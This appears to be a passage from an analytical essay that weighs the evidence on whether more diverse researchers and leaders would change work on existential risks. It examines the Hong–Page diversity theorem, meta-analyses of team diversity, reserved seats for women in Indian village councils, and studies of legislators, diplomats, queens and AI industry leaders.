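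An effect of 2.5 percentage points would mean about 37 more people in the field out of 1,470. If they all worked full time, the whole group's average time working in the field would rise from two hours a week to three. Not all of those hours would be new to the field, so the researchers should also ask employers to name the second-choice candidate for each job and find out what those candidates did instead.

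Missing survey answers could bias the result. Suppose the offer has no effect, and 5% of both groups work in the field. In the control group, 60% of people answer the final survey, whatever their job. In the group that received the offer, 90% of those working in the field answer, because they are grateful to the programme, and 60% of the rest do. Among those who answer, 5% of the control group and 7.3% of the other group would then work in the field, a difference almost equal to the effect the trial was designed to detect. Checking public career profiles for everyone on the list would guard against this.

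A student who gets the offer may also pass on what she learns to a friend in the control group, which would hide part of the effect. Dynarski and colleagues avoided this by randomizing whole schools, and an outreach trial could randomize whole universities. But students at the same university tend to end up in similar careers, so each one adds less information. With 20 students at each university and a modest correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the number of students needed in each group would rise from 1,470 to about 2,030, spread over roughly 100 universities.

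Few programmes could do this alone. At its 2024–25 rate, Magnify Mentoring would need about seven years to mentor 1,470 people, and it would also have to follow another 1,470 who got no mentor. MATS attracts about 2,200 applicants at a time but has places for around 120. Several programmes together could reach the required number within a few years if they asked the same questions and each filled some of its places by lottery.

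## Effects on the quality and direction of research

Even if every newcomer to a field displaces someone else, newcomers may change the field by doing better work or choosing different problems. Advocates of diversity often cite evidence that mixed teams outperform uniform ones. This evidence concerns what a given number of people achieve together, so it can't show that too few people work on preventing catastrophe.

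Suppose 50 researchers each work 40 hours a week on pandemic prevention, and a more varied staff of the same size would get 4% more done per hour. The more varied staff would produce as much as 52 of the current researchers, but would still work 2,000 hours a week in total.

### A theorem about diverse groups

The best-known theoretical argument comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and hires 20. If the 20 highest scorers all think alike, they will all get stuck at the same point, and 20 applicants picked at random might do better.

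In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one solution is the best. A problem solver is a rule that takes any starting solution and gives the solution where the search stops. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points. In a group, each member can start from where the previous one stopped, and the search ends only when nobody can move on. The theorem assumes that:

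1. no solver ever makes a solution worse, or moves again from its own stopping point;
2. no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
3. for every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on from it;
4. one solver has a higher average than all the others.

Hong and Page compared two groups of N₁ solvers. The first contains the best N₁ of N solvers drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. The second contains N₁ solvers drawn separately at random. They proved that, with probability one, there are sizes N and N₁ for which the second group does better than the first.

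Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, with four solutions and three solvers:

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

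Solver 1 is the best, but ten copies of it do no better than one, because they all get stuck at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. For example, starting from a, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves to c, and solver 1 finishes at d. Ten solvers drawn at random include both about 97% of the time, in which case they score 1. If we instead draw 100 solvers and keep the best ten, we will almost certainly get ten copies of solver 1, which score 0.75.

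Even solvers 2 and 3 beat solver 1 when they work together, with an average of 0.81. Romaniega's claim that no group without solver 1 could outperform it here is therefore wrong by the theorem's own measure, the average, although solver 1 does better than the other two when the search starts at c.

The theorem compares two groups of the same size, so it does not imply that a more diverse field would be larger.

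Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which each of 2,000 points on a circle had a random value between 0 and 100, and each solver searched for higher values using three step sizes of up to 12 points. Groups of ten random solvers reached 94.5 on average, compared with 92.6 for groups of the ten best, although in a typical run the random solvers were individually weaker (85.6 versus 87.1). With 20 solvers in each group, the random group's lead was about half as large.

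### Thompson's objections and the replies

Ten years later, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It was false because two solutions might have the same value, so one solver could move from the first to the second and another could move back. This satisfies the third assumption without improving anything. Adding the assumption that no two solutions have equal value fixes the problem.

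Her charge that the theorem is trivial is harder to answer. The assumptions guarantee that the whole pool working together finds the best solution and that the best solver alone sometimes fails. At the sizes the proof requires, the random group contains every solver in the pool, including the best one, while the supposedly superior group consists of copies of a single solver. An employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, and real people divide up their work. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm set to painting a house would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do.

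She also doubted that diversity explained the simulation's results. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She thought randomness explained the results instead, because it often improves algorithms.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) replied that Thompson's criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but valued her discussion of randomisation. Singer (2019) defended the original explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. The most informative reply is a new set of simulations by Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They repeated the original experiment on 1,000 random circles, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They then chose groups non-randomly, so that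 the members' step sizes covered as much of the available range as possible, and these groups beat the random ones.

Hong and Page's measure of diversity explains why Thompson got a different result. The measure treats a solver with steps of 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps of 3, 1 and 2, although they try the same three steps. Her maximally diverse groups could therefore contain a lot of repetition. She seems to be right about the theorem and wrong about the simulation.

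However, the simulation's result depends heavily on its settings. In the original version, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so the best solvers for one problem are no better than others at the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that "luckiest" describes them better. When neighbouring points had similar values, some solvers did well on many problems, as real experts do, and groups of the best solvers did slightly better than random groups (0.760 to 0.756 in one case). Random groups did better again when solvers could use a wider range of steps, or when all members searched at once instead of taking turns. Larger groups also favoured random solvers, while smaller groups favoured the best ones. In many respects, groups that mixed the best solvers with random ones did better than either kind alone.

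*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* is more pessimistic. It accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but concludes that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does. In work on existential risk, one guess is that diversity helps more in alignment research, which resembles the random circle because it has few methods with a long record of success, than in planning a vaccine stockpile, which draws on expertise that carries over from one outbreak to another. But most research teams are small, which favours ability.

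Hong and Page's model is also about functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and search for answers, which may not match the differences between people in the field and those missing from it. An economist from Lagos and one from Leeds who took the same degree may approach a problem identically, while two men from the same street, an epidemiologist and a lawyer, may approach it differently. Hong and Page think it plausible that race, gender and age influence how people think, but warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust.

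### Studies of real teams

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports in a registered meta-analysis. They committed to their methods before they had the results, which made it harder to pick an analysis that gave a pleasing answer. They divided diversity into three kinds:

| Kind of diversity | Examples | Correlation with team performance | 95% confidence interval |
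|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, ethnicity | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 |
| Cognitive | Education, personality, values | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 |
| Job-related | Job function, length of service | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 |

All three correlations are positive and statistically significant, but far below 0.1, the smallest value that Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as substantial. A team of average diversity has a 50% chance of performing above the median. For a team one standard deviation more diverse, the chance would be about 50.6% if the diversity were demographic and 51.7% if it were job-related.

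Results vary widely around these averages. For demographic diversity, about 80% of the underlying correlations probably lie between −0.18 and 0.21, so diversity may help some teams noticeably and harm others. Research and development teams had a higher overall correlation than other teams (0.058 compared with 0.020), especially for job-related diversity. But demographic diversity mattered no more in complex or creative work than in other work. Correlations were small and positive for gender and nationality, but not significant for age or for race or ethnicity.

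The data fit existential risk research imperfectly. Nearly half the studies were of management teams, and only 9% of the demographic results concerned race or ethnicity. The cognitive results test Hong and Page's idea only indirectly, because most of them are based on people's level of education or degree subject, not how they solve problems.

Publication bias may have raised the average correlation between demographic diversity and performance, though not by much, because most correlations weren't significant in either direction. Wallrich and colleagues estimated that only about a third of the expected significant negative correlations had been published. Selective reading may create a larger bias. Articles that set out to test a link between diversity and performance reported stronger correlations than articles that recorded diversity only as background, so someone who reads only articles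 about diversity will get too favourable an impression.

### Mixed teams in medical research

Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) examines 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000 and finds that those by teams of men and women are more novel and more highly cited than those by all-male or all-female teams. The advantage grows as the team's gender balance becomes more even, and it appears in small and large teams and across 45 subfields of medicine. The sample is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

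The link may, however, be due to a confounder, something that affects both a team's make-up and its success, so that the two are correlated even if neither causes the other. For example, able scientists might attract a wider range of collaborators. To address this, Yang and colleagues used fixed effects for individual researchers, which in essence compare a scientist's papers in mixed-gender teams with the same scientist's papers in single-gender teams. Mixed-gender teams still had an advantage in this comparison.

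This controls for differences between scientists that stay the same over time, but not for differences between each scientist's projects. A professor may write routine case reports with two male colleagues and recruit a larger, more varied team for an ambitious trial with a big grant. The trial would get more citations whatever the team's gender balance. Yang and colleagues therefore call gender balance a "correlate" of important discoveries.

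Barriers to women can create a misleading correlation between gender diversity and team performance. If they keep out all but the most able women, mixed teams will do better for that reason alone, and fairer hiring would shrink the advantage. A review, *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, calls the evidence on gender and team performance equivocal and cites research in which the association disappeared once the analysts controlled for members' individual abilities. This weakens the HuffPost essay's claim that groups with few women are less intelligent, because that claim depends on women improving the group in some way beyond their individual ability.

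Findings on creativity are similarly mixed. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* lists some earlier studies that found positive effects of gender diversity, some that found negative effects and some that found none.

### The cost of working together

Diverse teams also have to spend time understanding each other. *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes* (Specht and Crowston, 2022) studied 22 scientific working groups. The more diverse groups produced more papers and citations, apparently because they drew on a wider range of disciplines. But working across disciplines seemed to leave members less satisfied and less convinced that the group was effective, although gender balance partly made up for this.

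According to *The Team Science Readiness Framework for scientific research collaboration*, highly diverse research teams often struggle to establish a common vocabulary. For example, an AI engineer may use "verification" to mean a mathematical proof about a program, while an arms-control lawyer may use it to mean the inspection of a missile site. If sorting out such misunderstandings takes two hours of a 40-hour week, the team must be about 5% more productive in the other 38 hours to make up for the lost time. Hong and Page acknowledge that their model leaves out communication.

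This burden falls mostly on people who share a team. If separate groups pursue different approaches and read each other's results, the field gets much of the benefit of variety with fewer meetings. Having people who think differently across the field may therefore matter more than having them on every team.

### How identity affects the choice of topic

Newcomers may also change what a field works on. The clearest evidence comes from *Who do we invent for?* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2021), which used text analysis on American biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to produce inventions focused on women's health. Koning and colleagues concluded that thousands of inventions for women were never made, partly because there were too few female inventors.

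The 35% is a relative difference. If 10% of the all-male teams' patents focused on women's health, the figure for all-female teams would be 13.5%, and the great majority of their patents would still be about something else. The number of missing inventions also depends on whether new female inventors displace men. If each one replaced an equally productive man, every additional invention for women would come at the expense of an invention for someone else.

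*Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards to African-American/black scientists* (Hoppe et al., 2019) examines why the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gives Black applicants grants less often than white ones. Black applicants more often proposed studies of communities and populations, which the NIH funds less often than laboratory research on basic mechanisms. After controls for applicants' past achievements and other factors, topic choice accounted for more than a fifth of the gap in award rates.

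Newcomers with different interests may fail to change a field's direction because they can't get funding. This could easily happen in existential risk research, which has so few donors. If a donor rejects a Brazilian researcher's proposal on regional food supplies after a nuclear war and funds a familiar kind of AI project instead, the field's direction stays the same, and the field may also lose the researcher.

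Kozlowski and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, found the same general pattern across many disciplines. They examined more than five million articles by authors in the United States and inferred the authors' gender and race from their names. Authors from marginalised groups were more likely to publish on topics connected with their own identities. They also tended to work on less-cited topics, and they received fewer citations than others working on the same topic. Inferring race from names is unreliable for individuals but can reveal large patterns.

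In all three studies, much of the difference concerns subjects that affect some groups more than others. Extinction would kill everyone, so women have no more personal reason than men to study engineered pandemics. The pattern may apply better to catastrophes that most of humanity would survive. A researcher in Dhaka is more likely than one in Oxford to ask how Bangladesh would feed itself if smoke from a nuclear war shortened the growing season. Someone who uses a wheelchair may be the first to notice that a city's evacuation plan assumes everyone can take the stairs.

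### What applicants to MATS want to study

Men and women in AI safety lean towards different kinds of work. Among 719 people who applied to MATS for summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 and gave their gender, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) leaned most towards men and AI governance leaned most towards women. Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with each other and with people, also attracted a larger share of the women than of the men.

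Training could explain much of this. About 80% of people in physics and in software engineering, both common routes into interpretability, are men, while about 60% of people in the humanities are women. If so, the effect of recruiting more women on the field's direction depends on what they trained in, since female physicists would add to interpretability research and female historians would add to governance research.

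Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance. If about 28% of the 719 were women, as in summer 2024 alone, that is about 200 women. For a topic that half the applicants liked, random variation could produce a gap of up to eight percentage points. Applicants also state their interests before they know whether a mentor will take them, so many end up working on something else.

An invented example shows how a change in a field's gender balance could redirect research effort without increasing it. Suppose the field has 100 researchers. 
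Among the men, 40% work on interpretability and 20% on governance, and these percentages are reversed among the women. The rest work on other topics.

| Researchers working on | 80 men and 20 women | 50 men and 50 women |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 36 | 30 |
| Governance | 24 | 30 |
| Other topics | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Governance gains six researchers out of 100, and interpretability loses six. In general, the shift is the change in women's share of researchers multiplied by the difference between women's and men's interest in a field, here 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The shift is fairly small, even though women's share has risen from a fifth to half and their interest in governance is twice men's.

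The same reasoning applies to the balance of work between risks. Because women are much more common in epidemiology than in computer science, an institute with a fixed budget might hire more women by advertising to epidemiologists. It would then probably do more work on pandemics and less on AI.

### Whether a change of direction would reduce the risk

Moving six researchers from interpretability to governance reduces existential risk only if they would achieve more there. Nobody can measure this, but diminishing returns give some guidance. Suppose the value of work on each topic rises with the logarithm of the number of people doing it, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If *a* is the importance of interpretability and *b* the importance of governance, the move changes the total value by

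*a* × ln(30 ÷ 36) + *b* × ln(30 ÷ 24) ≈ −0.18*a* + 0.22*b*

This is positive when *b* is more than about 0.82 times *a*. So the move would be worthwhile even if governance were somewhat less important than interpretability, because fewer people worked on it to begin with. If governance were only half as important, the move would do harm.

People who would welcome such a shift can point to the field's leaders, who at the early 2026 summit ranked advocacy and policy well above technical research among the areas most in need of resources. Governance work may also be harder to automate. And a field made up mostly of people trained in mathematics and programming may underrate problems that those skills can't solve. Cremer and Kemp worry more broadly that a small group with unusual views decides which risks to study.

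The opposing view is that the field set its priorities by comparing problems, so changing them to suit new members' tastes would improve them only by luck. If the greatest danger is an AI system that hides its real aims, a way to examine how it works internally might matter more than additional policy papers. Women in the EA Survey rated near-term causes more highly than men did, so recruiting more widely within the movement might also draw effort away from existential risk.

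But that objection applies equally to current researchers. If men favour interpretability largely because many of them studied physics or programming, the current division of labour also reflects their backgrounds, not only a careful estimate of where an hour's work reduces risk the most. So the makeup of a field is little reason to trust its mix of topics, whether the field is today's or a more representative one.

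The field's demographic composition affects the direction of research most where researchers choose their own topics, as many academics do. Elsewhere, the direction depends mainly on the people who decide which posts to fund. For example, a fellowship with 20 places in governance and 40 in interpretability will fill them in that proportion whether its fellows are mostly men or mostly women. Someone who thinks governance needs more people can fund more governance posts, which is faster than waiting for the field's composition to change.

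## Whether the make-up of decision-makers changes action on catastrophic risks

The argument about decision-makers holds only if leaders from underrepresented groups would want more done about catastrophic risks and would have the power to get it done.

In the median voter model, leaders' own wishes don't affect policy, because candidates who want to win promise what the voter in the middle of the range of opinion wants, and then keep the promise. Comparing places that elect women with places that don't is a poor test of the model, because voters who elect women may also want different policies.

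### Reserved seats in Indian villages

India came close to running the ideal experiment. In the early 1990s, a constitutional amendment required states to reserve a third of village council headships for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people and looks after local wells, roads and buildings. Officials listed the councils in order of their old serial numbers and reserved every third one, so the reserved councils should differ from the rest only by chance.

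Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, surveyed villages from 161 councils in a district of West Bengal and 100 hamlets in a much poorer district of Rajasthan. They asked what the councils had built or repaired in the previous two years. Women headed every reserved council, but only 6.5% of the other councils in West Bengal and 1.7% in Rajasthan.

| | West Bengal, reserved | West Bengal, not reserved | Rajasthan, reserved | Rajasthan, not reserved |
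|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water facilities built or repaired, per village | 23.8 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Villages with roads in good condition | 41% | 23% | 90% | 98% |
| Councils with an informal school | 67% | 82% | – | – |

Except for irrigation, the differences match what women and men had asked their councils for. In both states, drinking water made up a larger share of women's requests for public works than of men's. Women asked for roads more often than men did in West Bengal but less often in Rajasthan, and the effect on roads was also opposite in the two states. Men in West Bengal requested irrigation far more than women did, but the reserved councils did not clearly build less of it.

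The women who became heads were also poorer, less educated and less experienced than the male heads, and less likely to run again, any of which could have affected their choices. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore compared them with men who were new to the job, with men who could not run for head again, and with men from similarly disadvantaged castes and tribes. The gap in water facilities stayed between 8 and 11 per village, though the smaller samples made these estimates less precise.

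The economists explain the result with a simple formula. If *w* is the policy the leader prefers, *m* is the policy that other influential people press for, and *α* is the leader's share of the power, then the policy that results is

*αw* + (1 − *α*)*m*

Replacing one leader with another changes policy by *α* times the difference between their preferences. In the villages, the difference in preferences was large because women fetch the water and so had strong reasons to want pumps nearby, and *α* was large because the head is the council's only full-time member. For existential risk, the difference in preferences may be close to zero, at least between men and women, since polls find that they consider extinction about equally plausible.

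The reserved councils in West Bengal also opened fewer schools, so they did not do more of everything. A health minister who builds up a vaccine stockpile must also take the money from something else, unless the total budget grows.

### Legislators' class

The evidence on class is weaker because seats in Congress are not randomly assigned. Carnes (2012), in *Does the Numerical Underrepresentation of the Working Class in Congress Matter?*, grouped members of the US House of Representatives who served between 1901 and 1996 by their last job before politics. Manual workers and union officials never made up more than about 2% of Congress, although working-class people were 50% to 60% of the nation. Carnes then compared the groups' voting records on two measures, a left–right scale based on every vote a member cast and a scorecard from the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions.

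Members from working-class jobs voted further to the left on economic policy than other members, especially those from business and other profit-making professions. Carnes considers this a hard test of whether background matters, because party leaders and interest groups watch these votes closely and leave members little freedom. But districts may explain part of the difference, since one with many steelworkers may be more likely both to elect a union official and to demand pro-union votes from whoever represents it. Controlling for known district characteristics reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

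Researchers also disagree about which kind of class background matters. Carnes prefers to measure it by occupation, partly because family background predicts ordinary Americans' political opinions only weakly or inconsistently. But Jacob Grumbach, a political scientist then at Berkeley, found that members of Congress with working-class childhoods were more likely to vote for policies such as a higher minimum wage and food aid, according to *Study suggests that in congress, working-class backgrounds matter* (2015). The link was strongest among Democrats. If only occupation matters, electing lawyers who grew up poor would change little.

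Making a legislature more representative in one respect may not help in others. Women's share of seats in American state legislatures rose from 8% to 24% between 1976 and 2007, while the share of legislators from working-class jobs fell from 5% to 3%, as Carnes and Lupu report in *How to Elect More Working-Class Americans and Why It Matters*. By 2025 the working-class share was under 2%.

Economic votes are only a rough guide to how these legislators would treat catastrophic risks. Someone who wants the government to do more to protect workers may also want it to impose safety rules on AI companies, but may think that wages and hospitals should come before a stockpile of masks that people may never need. A critique of Carnes's work from the Scholars Strategy Network (2013), an association of academics, argues that mobilising voters (changing *m* in the formula) may do more for poorer Americans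 than changing who sits in the legislature (changing *w*).

### Women in arms control

Women are a minority in diplomacy on nuclear and biological weapons. In *Still Behind the Curve*, Dalaqua, Egeland and Hugo (2019) counted delegates to international meetings on arms control and disarmament. Women averaged 32% of participants in meetings of more than 100 people and 20% in smaller ones. Countries that sent one person almost always sent a man. In three of the main forums in 2018, women were 34% of delegates and 24% of heads of delegation.

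The overall share seems to have changed little since. *Disarmament Orientation Course* (2025), a summary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that women make up an average of 34% of those in disarmament diplomacy. The diplomats who took the institute's introductory course between 2019 and 2025 were split more evenly, 46% to 54%, so the next generation of delegates may be more balanced.

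These counts show that women are underrepresented, but not that the talks would go differently if they weren't. Dalaqua and colleagues found that women's share of delegates has grown steadily for four decades, yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to some of their deepest nuclear cuts around the end of the Cold War, when fewer women took part. The end of the Cold War is an obvious reason for those cuts, so their timing isn't evidence against women's influence.

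Diplomats also have limited power over what they negotiate. A delegate who privately wants deep cuts in warheads still has to present her government's position, so her *α* is small. The topics covered in disarmament talks have changed over the same period. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 26 of the 77 resolutions that the General Assembly adopted from its disarmament committee in 2024 referred to gender or women's participation, three more than the year before. Meanwhile, world military spending rose for the ninth year in a row in 2023, to $2.44 trillion.

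Preferences differ much more between countries than between male and female diplomats. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. Governments that rarely influence nuclear strategy wanted more done, but they had no power over the weapons.

### Women in parliament and climate policy

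Parliaments have more control over climate policy, and they can act without waiting for an enemy to disarm. *Gender and climate change* (Mavisakalyan and Tarverdi, 2019) compared up to 91 countries on an index of climate laws and targets that runs from 0 to 1. The average score between 2005 and 2010 was 0.35, and Britain had the highest, at 0.80. Women held an average of 19% of parliamentary seats.

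After controls for income, trade, emissions, political regime and legal tradition, a share of women in parliament 10 percentage points higher was associated with a score 0.05 higher. A confounder could explain this. For example, voters who favor equality and public regulation might both elect more women and support climate laws. Mavisakalyan and Tarverdi calculate that unmeasured factors would have to matter more than the measured ones to explain the whole association.

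They also tried to isolate the effect of women's seats by using the number of years since women won the vote as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. By this method, a 10-percentage-point increase in women's share of seats raised the score by 0.12, more than twice the first estimate.

However, early suffrage probably also affects climate policy in other ways. Where women have voted for a century, they can push every party towards stricter environmental laws, even if the members of parliament are all men. The countries that gave women the vote first, such as New Zealand, Finland and Norway, also differ from later ones in many ways that are hard to measure. The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. If it held across the whole range, raising women's share of seats from 19% to 50% would raise an average country's score from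 0.35 to about 0.72, almost as high as Britain's. The first estimate implies a score of about 0.50, which is more plausible.

The result also varies with the measure. Having more women was associated with stronger domestic frameworks and rules for particular industries, but not with more international cooperation as the index defines it. The association also appeared in an index of environmental regulation in 33 mostly large or rich economies and in experts' ratings of countries' international climate policy. It did not appear in their ratings of national policy or in an older index covering only 24 countries.

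Mavisakalyan and Tarverdi note that opinion surveys may not extend to politicians, because women who pursue power in a mostly male institution may resemble the men there more than they resemble other women. They cite a study of the Swedish parliament that found no robust gender difference in environmental concern, although the Swedish public showed one. Another study they cite found that women in the US House were more favourable to environmental protection than men. The link between women's seats and climate laws is therefore suggestive at best. Climate change is also the risk with the most developed public debate, so a similar comparison for laws on engineered viruses might find no link.

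### Queens and war

The strongest causal evidence on rulers' gender and war comes from *Queens* (Dube and Harish, 2020), a study of European states between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries. It found that states fought more wars under queens than under kings, the opposite of what most advocates would expect.

States might have been more willing to accept a queen in quiet times, or in troubled ones, so simply comparing queens' reigns with kings' could mislead. Dube and Harish instead used family circumstances that didn't depend on whether the country was about to go to war. Succession usually favoured sons, so a queen was more likely if the previous monarchs' firstborn child was a girl, or if they had a sister who could inherit.

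This still requires that the lack of a male heir did not itself cause wars, but sometimes it may have. Frederick II of Prussia invaded Silesia within two months of Maria Theresa inheriting the Habsburg lands in 1740, while several rulers were disputing her right to inherit. A war like that could be due to the succession as much as to anything the new ruler wanted.

The pattern also depended on marriage. Other states were more likely to attack unmarried queens than unmarried kings, while married queens were more likely than married kings to attack others. Dube and Harish suggest that queens were more likely than kings to enlist their spouses to help them govern, which left them better able to fight. If so, the wars reflect a queen's ability to fight and how vulnerable she looked at least as much as her desire to fight.

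Hereditary monarchs are a poor model for elected leaders with nuclear weapons, but the study is still evidence against the idea that female leaders bring peace. Cremer and Kemp cite research in which women's suffrage was associated with a lower likelihood of conflict. The two findings are compatible because a peaceful electorate restrains leaders of either sex.

### Who leads on AI

Almost nobody has studied whether the gender, class or nationality of AI company leaders predicts their support for safety measures, and there may be too few of these leaders for such a study to give a clear answer. Suppose women run two of the ten leading companies and men run the other eight. If both women and four of the men support a safety law, support is 100% among the women and 50% among the men. But if six supporters were chosen at random from the ten leaders, both women would be among them a third of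 the time.

Men hold most of these positions, including about 87% of executive posts in the AI industry, according to LinkedIn. They disagree widely about the risks. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all men, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears.

One person's decisions can vary even when their background stays the same. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. A year later he signed a narrower one, which mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The contents of the bills and the politics around them had changed.

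Women have held some important public posts. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the government. She left in early 2025 after a change of president, and that June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name. At the UN, Ambassador Maritza Chan of Costa Rica and a colleague from Spain led the 2025 negotiations that set up a scientific panel and a regular international dialogue on AI, according to *Bios for CSW70 (Empowering Women in the Nuclear Field)* (2026). A different pair of diplomats might have achieved the same, so neither case provides much evidence about the effect of a leader's gender.

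Legislatures would make a better test, since hundreds of members vote on the same AI bills. Researchers could apply Carnes's method to these votes and compare men with women, or former manual workers with former executives, within the same party. Close elections would be better still, because districts where a woman narrowly beat a man should be much like those where a man narrowly beat a woman. A difference in how the winners vote would then be easier to attribute to the winners rather than their districts, although the winners might differ in party and experience as well as gender.

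### Other reasons for low priority

Leaders of any background face pressures that discourage them from spending to prevent catastrophes, and these can outweigh their own views. Suppose, as an invented example, that men in parliament would on average spend $10 billion on pandemic prevention and women $12 billion, while everyone else with influence presses for $5 billion. If members' own views have a weight of 0.3 and the outside pressure 0.7, a parliament that is 30% women will spend $6.68 billion and one that is half women will spend $6.80 billion, an increase of $120 million, or about 2%. If everyone else pressed for $6 billion instead, spending would rise by $700 million, nearly six times as much.

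Short electoral terms are one such pressure. If a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any year, the chance that it starts within a four-year term is about 4%, compared with roughly 40% over 50 years. A president who pays for preparations will probably leave office before they are needed, and voters rarely reward a leader for a disaster that didn't happen. A president who grew up poor faces the same pressure. The Indian results suggest that leaders' preferences still affect what they do, because the reserved councils built more water facilities even than councils headed by men who could not seek the headship again. However, villagers could use a new pump before the next election, while pandemic preparations would probably not be needed by then.

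A change of leaders also wouldn't stop countries from free riding on one another. Suppose one of 100 equal-sized countries could build a disease surveillance system that costs it $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over all 100. Its own share of the benefit would be $100 million. A government twice as worried about pandemics would value that share at $200 million, and still wouldn't build the system.

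A government that gives some weight to foreigners might. If it values each dollar of benefit abroad at a fraction *f* of a dollar at home, then in billions of dollars the system is worth building when

0.1 + 9.9*f* > 1

or when *f* is above about 0.09. So a modest concern for people in other countries would achieve what a doubling of fear would not. Leaders with family abroad, or who have lived in several countries, may have more of this concern, but that is speculation. Large countries also free ride less, because more of the benefit stays at home.

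Commercial competition puts AI companies in a similar position. A chief executive who thinks her next model is dangerous can delay it, but if four rivals continue, this may postpone the danger by only a few weeks, and her company will have lost customers and investors. Boards are also unlikely to appoint someone who would give up the lead, or to keep her for long, so more diverse executives could easily have much the same attitude to risk as the present ones. Representation would matter more among legislators, because they can impose a delay on every company at once.

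Low public salience, meaning that the public pays a subject little attention compared with others, is the hardest of these pressures for the representation argument to overcome. Voters tell pollsters they want safety rules for AI but seldom rank AI among their most important issues. A parliament that perfectly mirrored the public would share those priorities, and might give existential risk less attention than a few unusual leaders would.

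These pressures also fit the timing better. Interest in pandemics or nuclear war can rise and fall within months, while the demographic make-up of governments changes slowly. Demographic make-up therefore can't explain these swings, although it could still affect how much governments do on average.

### Trust and public support

Representation could also help without changing what leaders want, if people are more willing to cooperate with a government that includes people like them. In countries where politicians from working-class jobs are rare, citizens trust their government less, according to research that Carnes and Lupu cite. Distrust could instead be the cause, since people who distrust politics are less likely to stand for office. Countries with strong unions may both elect more workers and have more trusted governments, which could also explain the link.

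The Indian experiment offers better, though mixed, evidence about participation. In West Bengal, women made up 9.8% of those at village meetings where a woman headed the council and 6.9% elsewhere. Total attendance did not rise, so more women came and fewer men did. Women had also brought a request or complaint to the council in 20% of villages where a woman headed it, compared with 11% elsewhere, though chance could more easily explain that difference. In Rajasthan, having a woman head the council made no detectable difference to either measure.

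Even a small gain in cooperation could be valuable in a pandemic. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and anyone who follows the rules on isolation and masks passes on 80% fewer infections. If 80% of people comply, the average number of new infections per case is

3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 1.08

and the outbreak keeps growing. If 90% comply, the average falls to 0.84 and the outbreak shrinks. No study has found that a more representative cabinet would raise compliance by 10 percentage points, or by any particular amount. Researchers could at least begin to find out by asking random halves of a sample to read the same emergency advice from officials with different backgrounds, though what people say they would do in a survey may differ from what they do in an outbreak.
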